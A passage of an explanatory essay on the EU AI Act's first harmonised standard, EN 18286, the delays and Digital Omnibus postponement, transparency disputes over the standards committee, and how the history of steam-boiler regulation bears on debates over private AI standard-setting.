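Article 17 also contains duties that would not belong in a general management standard. In a July 2026 webinar, BSI (2026) found that neither ISO 9001, the main standard in the ISO 9000 series, nor ISO/IEC 42001 supplied the strategy for regulatory compliance that the article requires. EN 18286 therefore follows the order of Article 17 instead of the usual layout of an ISO management standard. It covers the whole life of an AI system and applies to providers of any size, in any sector. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate will have done some of the work, but the certificate doesn't give it the legal benefit.

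Once JTC 21 has a complete draft, CEN and CENELEC put it out to a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment through a national body. The national bodies then normally hold a formal vote. The Commission assesses the published text before giving it any legal effect. For other laws it has often hired consultants to do this, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting*, but for the AI Act it decided to use its own staff. They use a checklist to assess, among other things, whether the standard is consistent with EU law, whether its wording leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether others could reproduce its tests. Under the checklist, requirements should also concern the product and not the maker's competence or resources. EN 18286, a quality management standard, fits this last criterion badly, but it could hardly have avoided this because Article 17 itself regulates the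 provider's organisation.

If the assessment is favourable, the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulation, records that EN 18286 became applicable on 14 October 2026 through Implementing Decision 2026/2274. The Commission announced the citation on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

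Citation creates the presumption of conformity. A provider that follows EN 18286 is now presumed to meet the parts of Article 17 that the standard covers, and an authority that disagrees has to prove otherwise. Member states and the European Parliament can still object to a cited standard, and the Commission may then keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

The presumption of conformity extends only to the requirements that a standard covers. A provider with an exemplary quality system gets no presumption that its product is accurate, robust or secure, because standards for those requirements don't exist yet. Like ISO's best-known AI standard, Europe's first harmonised one specifies how a company should organise its work but not how well its AI must perform.

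### Missed deadlines and the Digital Omnibus

CEN and CENELEC missed the April 2025 deadline for delivering all the standards. In June 2025 the Commission issued an updated request with a deadline of August 2025, which they also missed, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing on the timetable that its research service updated in October 2026.

In February 2025, two months before the deadline, about a dozen Commission officials reviewed every draft. They found basic problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope.

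In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC agreed that, as an exceptional measure, they could publish a standard without a formal vote if the enquiry on the draft went well (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). JTC 21 would address any enquiry comments in the next version of the standard. CEN and CENELEC stressed that the measure was temporary and that the enquiry remained open to everyone.

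Under the older procedure, objectors received a considered reply before a standard was published, which was part of what made these committees credible. Under the shortcut, a critic may have to wait for the second edition while companies use the first to show that they comply with the law. The committee adopted the shortcut because of a legislator's timetable. A positive enquiry still requires broad support among the national bodies, so the standard isn't imposed over their objections, but the consensus is weaker than under the older procedure.

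Even so, EN 18286 took another year. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286* (2025) shows that the draft was due to be submitted to enquiry on 10 September 2025 and was submitted on 30 October. CEN and CENELEC approved the standard in June 2026, according to their *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, and announced its publication on 30 July in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). About three years and five months passed between the original request and the citation. On 21 October 2026, when the Parliament's researchers last updated their briefing, all the other requested standards were still under development.

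The EU postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems to accommodate the standards committees, through an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The rules had been due to apply two or three years after the Act, in August 2026 and August 2027, according to JRC's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Commission's research service. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* reported on 29 June 2026 that the Council of member states had given the amendment its final approval. It took effect on 27 July, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), less than a week before the first of the rules would have applied.

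The Act's duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in sensitive uses such as hiring and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside products that already have their own EU safety rules. The amendment cites the missing standards as one reason for the change. Harmonised standards are voluntary in principle, and the duties could have applied without them, but the EU wasn't willing to enforce general requirements before private committees had explained how to meet them. The committees' lateness therefore delayed the legal protection too.

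Standardisation is further behind for general-purpose models, such as those used in ChatGPT and Gemini. The Act allows harmonised standards for them too, but by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any. It points their makers to a voluntary code of practice. Following the code can help a company show that it complies with the Act, but does not give it the presumption of conformity.

### Common specifications and the 2026 reform proposal

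Article 41 of the AI Act lets the Commission adopt "common specifications", technical rules of its own, if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver inadequate standards. Providers that follow these specifications get the same presumption of conformity as those that follow a harmonised standard. CEN and CENELEC had missed two deadlines, so the Commission had an obvious occasion to use this power.

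In its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said that it was concerned about the delay but had no plans for common specifications at that stage. It said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps, and would reconsider common specifications if the finished standards failed its assessment. It justified waiting on the grounds that the committees' work reflects the state of the art and a consensus of industry and society. The Commission would presumably also struggle to find enough experts to write the specifications faster by itself.

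In October 2026 the Commission proposed a broader reform of European standardisation. It wants to cut the average time for producing a standard from six years to four, and to clarify the rules on common specifications, the fallback when standards are not ready. By comparison, the original AI timetable looks unrealistic, because it allowed less than two years for standards in ten areas of a young technology. Even at the proposed four-year average, standards requested in May 2023 would have arrived in May 2027, nine months after the first of the Act's original dates for high-risk systems (August 2026) and a few months before the second. Clearer rules on the fallback might help more than faster production, since they would give the standards bodies a reason to take deadlines seriously.

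### Free access and closed meetings

The EU's courts have gradually treated harmonised standards more like law. In 2016, in a dispute over crushed stone supplied for an Irish building, the Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law. It added that the Commission must monitor the drafting in detail. Two non-profit groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, then asked the Commission for copies of four standards on toy safety and on nickel in products that touch the skin. The Commission refused, to protect the standards bodies' copyright. On 5 March 2024 the Court ruled for the groups, finding an overriding public interest in disclosing the standards because they have legal effects. The tobacco ruling of April 2026 took the same approach.

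The Commission reads the 2024 ruling narrowly. In its view, a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, so the ruling doesn't apply to drafts and never applies to minutes or experts' contributions. On this reading, anyone should now be able to obtain EN 18286 from the Commission, but the drafts on accuracy and robustness remain internal documents of CEN and CENELEC, except during the public enquiry. This is probably a correct account of current law, but it means the public gains its full right to read a standard only after drafting is finished.

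Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, objected to this secrecy. It had asked about JTC 21 in December 2024, and the European Commission (2025) replied in January that CEN and CENELEC were private bodies and that it was not responsible for what they wrote or how they worked. In May the group asked for the minutes of Working Group 2 and the affiliations of JTC 21's experts. The Commission replied that it held neither. The committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed an expert. When participants use information from outside the official minutes, the code of conduct forbids them to reveal each other's identity or employer without consent.

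The group complained to the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, in July 2025. It thought a few large companies dominated the work, so it wanted the Commission to have the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes published, make consultants name their clients, and improve the balance of interests.

The Commission was more forthcoming in its reply to the inquiry than in its letter of January 2025, and accepted that it had a "central role" before, during and after the drafting. Seven of its officials attend JTC 21 as non-voting observers. The Commission also cited a questionnaire from March 2025 in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. That figure is hard to assess because the results are on the committee's private platform and "independents" could include consultants with industrial clients. The complainant had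 wanted to find out whether they did.

Some of the other evidence in the reply is stronger. Groups representing consumers, trade unions, small firms and environmental interests all follow the work. EU grants for all their standards work average €1.37 million a year for the consumer group, ANEC, and €366,000 for the trade unions. ANEC has experts in every working group of JTC 21, and a trade union representative has led a task group on inclusiveness since January 2023. This is a real improvement on the tobacco committee, where hardly anyone spoke for smokers. But the environmental group mostly monitors the work, and the Commission concedes that such organisations still struggle with the length and cost of the process.

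The Commission rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Such a rule would exclude everyone who works for an AI provider and lose much of the technical knowledge. The founders of ASTM and the American committee reached the same conclusion a century ago and let manufacturers in. But they also required a balance between makers, buyers and independent experts, and outsiders can't check that balance without knowing who employs the members. Publishing members' affiliations would exclude nobody, but the Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model.

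Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026. In the summary of her decision, the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration. She accepted that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, that it reviews the substance of their standards before approving them, and that it is working to involve more of civil society. She also encouraged it to use the means at its disposal to make the standards bodies' procedures more transparent, and made a series of suggestions. The public announcement two days later, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), led with this call for transparency. An Ombudsman's suggestions don't bind the Commission, which maintains that the rules of procedure at CEN and CENELEC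 are their own internal affair. However, the Commission writes the requests for standards, pays grants towards the drafting and decides which standards to cite.

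## What writers on AI draw from the history and whether it carries over

Writers on AI disagree about whether committees like these should set rules for AI, and much of the argument depends on what earlier committees achieved. The strongest case against their doing so is in *Regulatory Markets* (2026), by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, who works at the AI company Anthropic. The paper cites *Engineering Rules* twice, once on screw threads and steel rails and once on steam boilers.

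Hadfield and Clark's complaint has two parts. One, which they call the technical deficit, is that rules on AI don't say what a system must do. Canada's toy rules, by contrast, set a test for a doll's fabric. The fabric is held at 45 degrees and fails if it ignites within one second of touching a flame and the flame then travels 127 millimetres in seven seconds or less. They find nothing comparable in Western rules that defines a "fair" or "explainable" AI system.

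Governments expect standards bodies to fill this gap. Hadfield and Clark say this creates a "democratic deficit", because many of the missing details are choices about values. A 2021 ISO report on bias, for example, offers a set of statistical measures. Elsewhere in the economy, judges, juries and specialised regulators decide what counts as discrimination, and they ultimately answer to the public. Hadfield and Clark think more open committees wouldn't solve this, because the members still wouldn't answer to voters.

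They use the history to explain why this mattered less in the past. Standards for screw threads and rails mainly helped markets work. Boilers endangered the public, but the writers say "we can all agree that boilers on riverboats should not explode." In their account, the private Franklin Institute dealt with the problem through safety standards in 1836. They also say this work needed no democratic oversight, which the boiler record doesn't support.

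### Steam boilers, 1824 to 1914

In 1824 members of the House of Representatives discussed banning high-pressure steamboat engines. They had almost no information about engines or boilers, according to Invention and Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, and the resolution died. That year, mechanics and inventors in Philadelphia founded the Franklin Institute.

The Franklin Institute later supplied some of the knowledge that Congress had lacked. A committee ran experiments on boiler explosions, and the Institute published the first report in 1836. According to the report's title, the committee made the experiments "for the Treasury Department", so the government was paying for private expertise. Brockmann, in *Exploding Steamboats Senate Debates and Technical Reports*, puts the deaths by 1838 at over two thousand. In his account, the investigators also drafted an effective bill, but the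 version that Congress took up lacked a key part.

The law of 1838 was weak. *Gently Down the Stream* (2002), a study of the steamboat laws, lists the obstacles Congress faced. Steamboat owners were opposed, experts disagreed about what caused the explosions, and there were serious doubts about whether the federal government could interfere with private property in this way. The encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852* reports that seven explosions killed more than 700 people in the eight months before Congress acted again.

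In 1852 the U.S. Congress passed a much stronger law. Federal inspectors examined hulls, boilers and engines, and a passenger steamboat couldn't get its papers until it complied. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) describes how the act also reformed the corps of steamboat engineers and created a permanent inspection service. The government could get the engineering wrong too. Bernhardt treats the Evans safety guard, a device the Treasury Department introduced, as a failure.

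*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* uses data on explosions, deaths and traffic to estimate what the laws achieved. Unlike the 1838 law, the 1852 law cut explosions dramatically at first. But boilers had been getting steadily safer per person-mile from the beginning, presumably in part because an explosion also destroyed the owner's boat. The study suggests the federal government may have done more for safety by conducting and spreading basic research than by regulating.

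Boilers on land kept exploding. In *The True Harnessing of Steam*, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) counts more than 2,000 explosions in the 1880s, its first decade. In March 1905, a boiler explosion in a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. Boiler rules became state law in 1908, and ASME published the first edition of its Boiler Code in 1914. Design World describes considerable resistance from industry. Some companies called the rules government overreach, and some opposed any limit on steam pressure.

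Private engineers supplied the experiments and eventually a detailed code. The state paid for the early research, and only it could inspect every boat, withhold a boat's papers and overrule an owner who wanted more pressure. This weakens Hadfield and Clark's example but supports their conclusion. Everyone agreed that boilers shouldn't explode, but not on how much power owners should give up to prevent it, or whether the government could make them. Congress took 28 years to answer these political questions properly.

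### The case for private standards

Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, defend private standards as the best realistic option for AI. They don't cite *Engineering Rules*, and most of the history they use is that of the internet. They compare standards with regulation as it really works, including its slow procedures and shortage of experts. They make five main claims.

Expertise is the most convincing of these. Regulators struggle to hire when salaries for new AI PhDs can reach $800,000, and developers are the first to see how their systems fail. The Congress of 1824 shows what happens when legislators know nothing about a technology. But experts can know about a flaw and leave it in place, as the tobacco committee did. Mueller and Yoo accept that companies may use their superior knowledge for their own ends. They point out that a committee with 15 per cent of its members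 from civil society groups could in theory declare consensus even if most of those members objected. One remedy they suggest is to require consensus within each class of participants.

Writers on AI also expect private bodies to move faster than governments. ChatGPT forced the EU to rewrite its draft AI Act. A vetoed California bill, SB 1047, would have regulated models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, and within months the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 reportedly matched leading Western models using far less computation. Even so, the EU turned its 2021 proposal into law in about three years, less time than its standards committees took to produce their first harmonised standard.

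China went faster than either. Its rules for generative AI took effect in August 2023, and by 2024 a state-authorised standards committee had turned them into numerical tests. A model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the test questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer. Hadfield and Clark, who describe these tests, note that a one-party state can intervene directly in companies, and that the effect on the quality of the systems is unknown. Speed is not always good, and Mueller and Yoo themselves use ISO's failed network standards as a warning against standardising before anyone knows what works.

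The argument from experiment is that rival standards can compete until the better one wins. Many people expected Bluetooth to become the usual way of connecting devices to a local network, but Wi-Fi had better range and speed and displaced it. Tim Berners-Lee found the IETF slow and could leave it to start W3C. Such competition works when the people choosing a standard suffer from a bad choice. Anyone can notice a weak wireless signal, but an applicant rejected by biased software had no say in choosing it. Mueller and Yoo admit that companies will mostly decide which standards succeed, and that a standard against bias may not help their profits. But they argue that a company would risk a public backlash if it chose a lax standard over a stricter one with wider support.

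The shipping container supports their claim that private standards cross borders easily, but the long dispute over inches and metric units counts against it. Mueller and Yoo concede that AI needs global uniformity less than the internet does. Governments also interfere in private standards bodies. At 3GPP, which sets standards for mobile networks, representatives of Chinese companies were reportedly expected to keep proof that they had voted for a Huawei candidate.

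Finally, Mueller and Yoo argue that the threat of regulation will push companies to adopt serious standards voluntarily. Steamboat owners faced such a threat from 1824, and their boats became safer. But the sudden fall in explosions after 1852 suggests that the owners could have done considerably more and didn't until inspectors arrived. The argument is also in tension with the one about expertise, because if regulators understand AI as poorly as Mueller and Yoo fear, companies have less reason to take their threats seriously.

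### Dividing the work

In *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi take a position between the two. For this Oxford study, supported by a research grant from ISO, they interviewed 50 experts on AI standards and focused on fairness in large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. They cite *Engineering Rules* once, for the point that the internet needed common standards to function. AI systems mostly don't need them, so their developers have less reason to attend standards committees. Interviewees said that OpenAI and several other leading developers were largely absent from the committees.

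Roberts and Ziosi take their main historical idea from an earlier book by Murphy and Yates, a 2009 study of ISO. Since the 1990s ISO has tended to move away from "leading-edge" technology, where it struggled, towards "trailing-edge" problems that people already understand fairly well. Roberts and Ziosi recommend the same for AI, with ISO and IEC writing general standards for processes and management, and more agile organisations writing the detailed tests. For the tests, they suggest government AI safety institutes and consortia such as MLCommons, which publishes AI benchmarks. An ISO standard takes 18 to 36 months, which is too long for testing methods that have to keep up with new models.

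This division suits ISO's record, but the tobacco committee is a bad precedent for it, because that committee left the technical work to the industry's own chemists. It therefore matters a lot who writes the tests. A government institute answers to the public, but the Frontier Model Forum, which also publishes technical guidance, is an alliance of leading AI developers. Roberts and Ziosi report that MLCommons already has a formal link to ISO and IEC's AI committees, while the committees' relations with the government institutes look weak. The relations with the institutes most need strengthening.

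In Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting*, Cofone is more concerned with whether anyone can write a standard than with which body writes it. The essay doesn't mention the book. Cofone says engineers and lawyers rarely share a vocabulary. Engineers ask how a system fails and how to test it, while lawyers ask who is responsible and how a person can challenge a decision. The AI Act, for example, requires that high-risk systems be accurate and that people be able to oversee them, but it doesn't say what to do when the most accurate system is one that people can't effectively oversee.

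Until someone settles such questions, each company answers them in its own compliance documents, and courts may later accept those answers as what the law means. Cofone cites the Dutch childcare benefits scandal as a warning. The tax authority used a risk-scoring algorithm and wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud, and no published standard set an acceptable error rate. A standard might not have stopped the authority, but the families and their lawyers could have measured its conduct against one.

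American employment law offers a better example. In 1978 federal agencies issued guidelines on how employers should compare hiring-test pass rates between groups and how large a gap counted as a problem. The guidelines combined legal and technical knowledge as Cofone wants, but they were meant for paper tests, and nobody has written an equivalent for machine learning. Cofone would have lawyers and engineers draft each provision together, and offers a useful test of whether a regulator can use the result to judge a company by something other than the company's own choices. A limit on boiler pressure passes easily, while EN 18286, which covers procedures and not accuracy, passes only in part.

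### Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

Many of the successful historical standards, such as those for shipping containers, benefited the firms that followed them. Some AI standards do too, including those for moving data between cloud services, but Roberts and Ziosi found little demand for them so far. Most AI standards are meant to prevent harm to other people, which costs the company money and mainly benefits someone else. But accidents are expensive for AI companies too. In August 2025 a jury ordered Tesla to pay more than $240 million over a fatal crash involving its Autopilot system. Such costs give firms a reason to prevent visible accidents, as they did for steamboat owners, but much less reason to prevent harms that victims can't easily trace, such as a biased rejection.

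Measurement science is also less mature for AI than it was for most products that committees standardised. Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, argue from the history of American accident law that standards usually follow experience. Railway associations worked out standards for brakes and couplings before federal law adopted them, and car safety standards came after decades of driving. Hurwitz and Lu call the present "standards-first" approach to AI historically unusual, though they admit this is an intuition. Experts haven't even agreed on what to measure in AI. Fairness, for example, has several statistical definitions, and no system can satisfy them all.

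The boiler case is a good argument for public spending on AI testing, and a weaker one for setting detailed requirements before the tests work. The Treasury paid for boiler experiments when the science was poor, and thousands of people died while Congress hesitated, so the case doesn't show that governments should wait.

Hadfield and Clark are right that AI committees face moral questions more often than committees on screw threads did. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees gave the example of the American four-fifths rule, under which a hiring process may be discriminatory if one group's selection rate is below 80 per cent of the most favoured group's. The interviewee said a standard built on this rule would be illegal to use in Britain. Mueller and Yoo reply that a well-run committee is a reasonable place to negotiate over values. A more promising answer is for public authorities to choose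 the threshold and a committee to work out how to measure it. How to measure it is also partly a moral question, because it depends on which definition of fairness is used, but legislators can choose the definition openly and leave the committee a narrower task.

Unequal attendance has changed least since the steelmakers filled ASTM's early committee. One interviewee said that large technology companies pay experts to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society representatives struggle to find five. Another thought a newcomer needed more than 18 months to feel comfortable with the procedures. Large companies can also place employees on several national committees at once, which weakens the protection that one vote per country is supposed to give. Broader participation also has a drawback, since newcomers sometimes reopened questions on which the others had nearly agreed.

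Mueller and Yoo answer that government is no better, citing a finding that industry had 170 times as many informal contacts with the US Environmental Protection Agency as public interest groups did. This is a fair point against anyone who thinks regulation removes the imbalance. But AI has the further problem that some of its most important developers have stayed away, whereas the early committees admitted manufacturers to win their support.

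The boiler comparison is most useful on enforcement. Europe's arrangement resembles the later boiler laws, in which private experts supply the details and public authorities enforce the duty. The United States relies more on courts, which, according to Hurwitz and Lu, almost never treat compliance with a standard as conclusive. In 1932, for example, a court held tugboat owners negligent for not carrying radios, although carrying them was not the industry's custom. Mueller and Yoo add that the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that falsely claims to follow a standard. But victims sue after the harm has occurred, and only if they find out about it.

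Hadfield and Clark propose letting private regulators compete under public control. The government would set the outcomes it wanted, such as hiring without discrimination, and license private firms to achieve them. AI companies would have to hire one of these firms. Companies might choose the most lenient regulator, much as a company today can choose and pay its own ISO certifier. To prevent this, the government would audit the regulators. The auditors would need a reliable way to measure discrimination or safety, so the plan depends on the same immature science as the standards it is meant to improve on.
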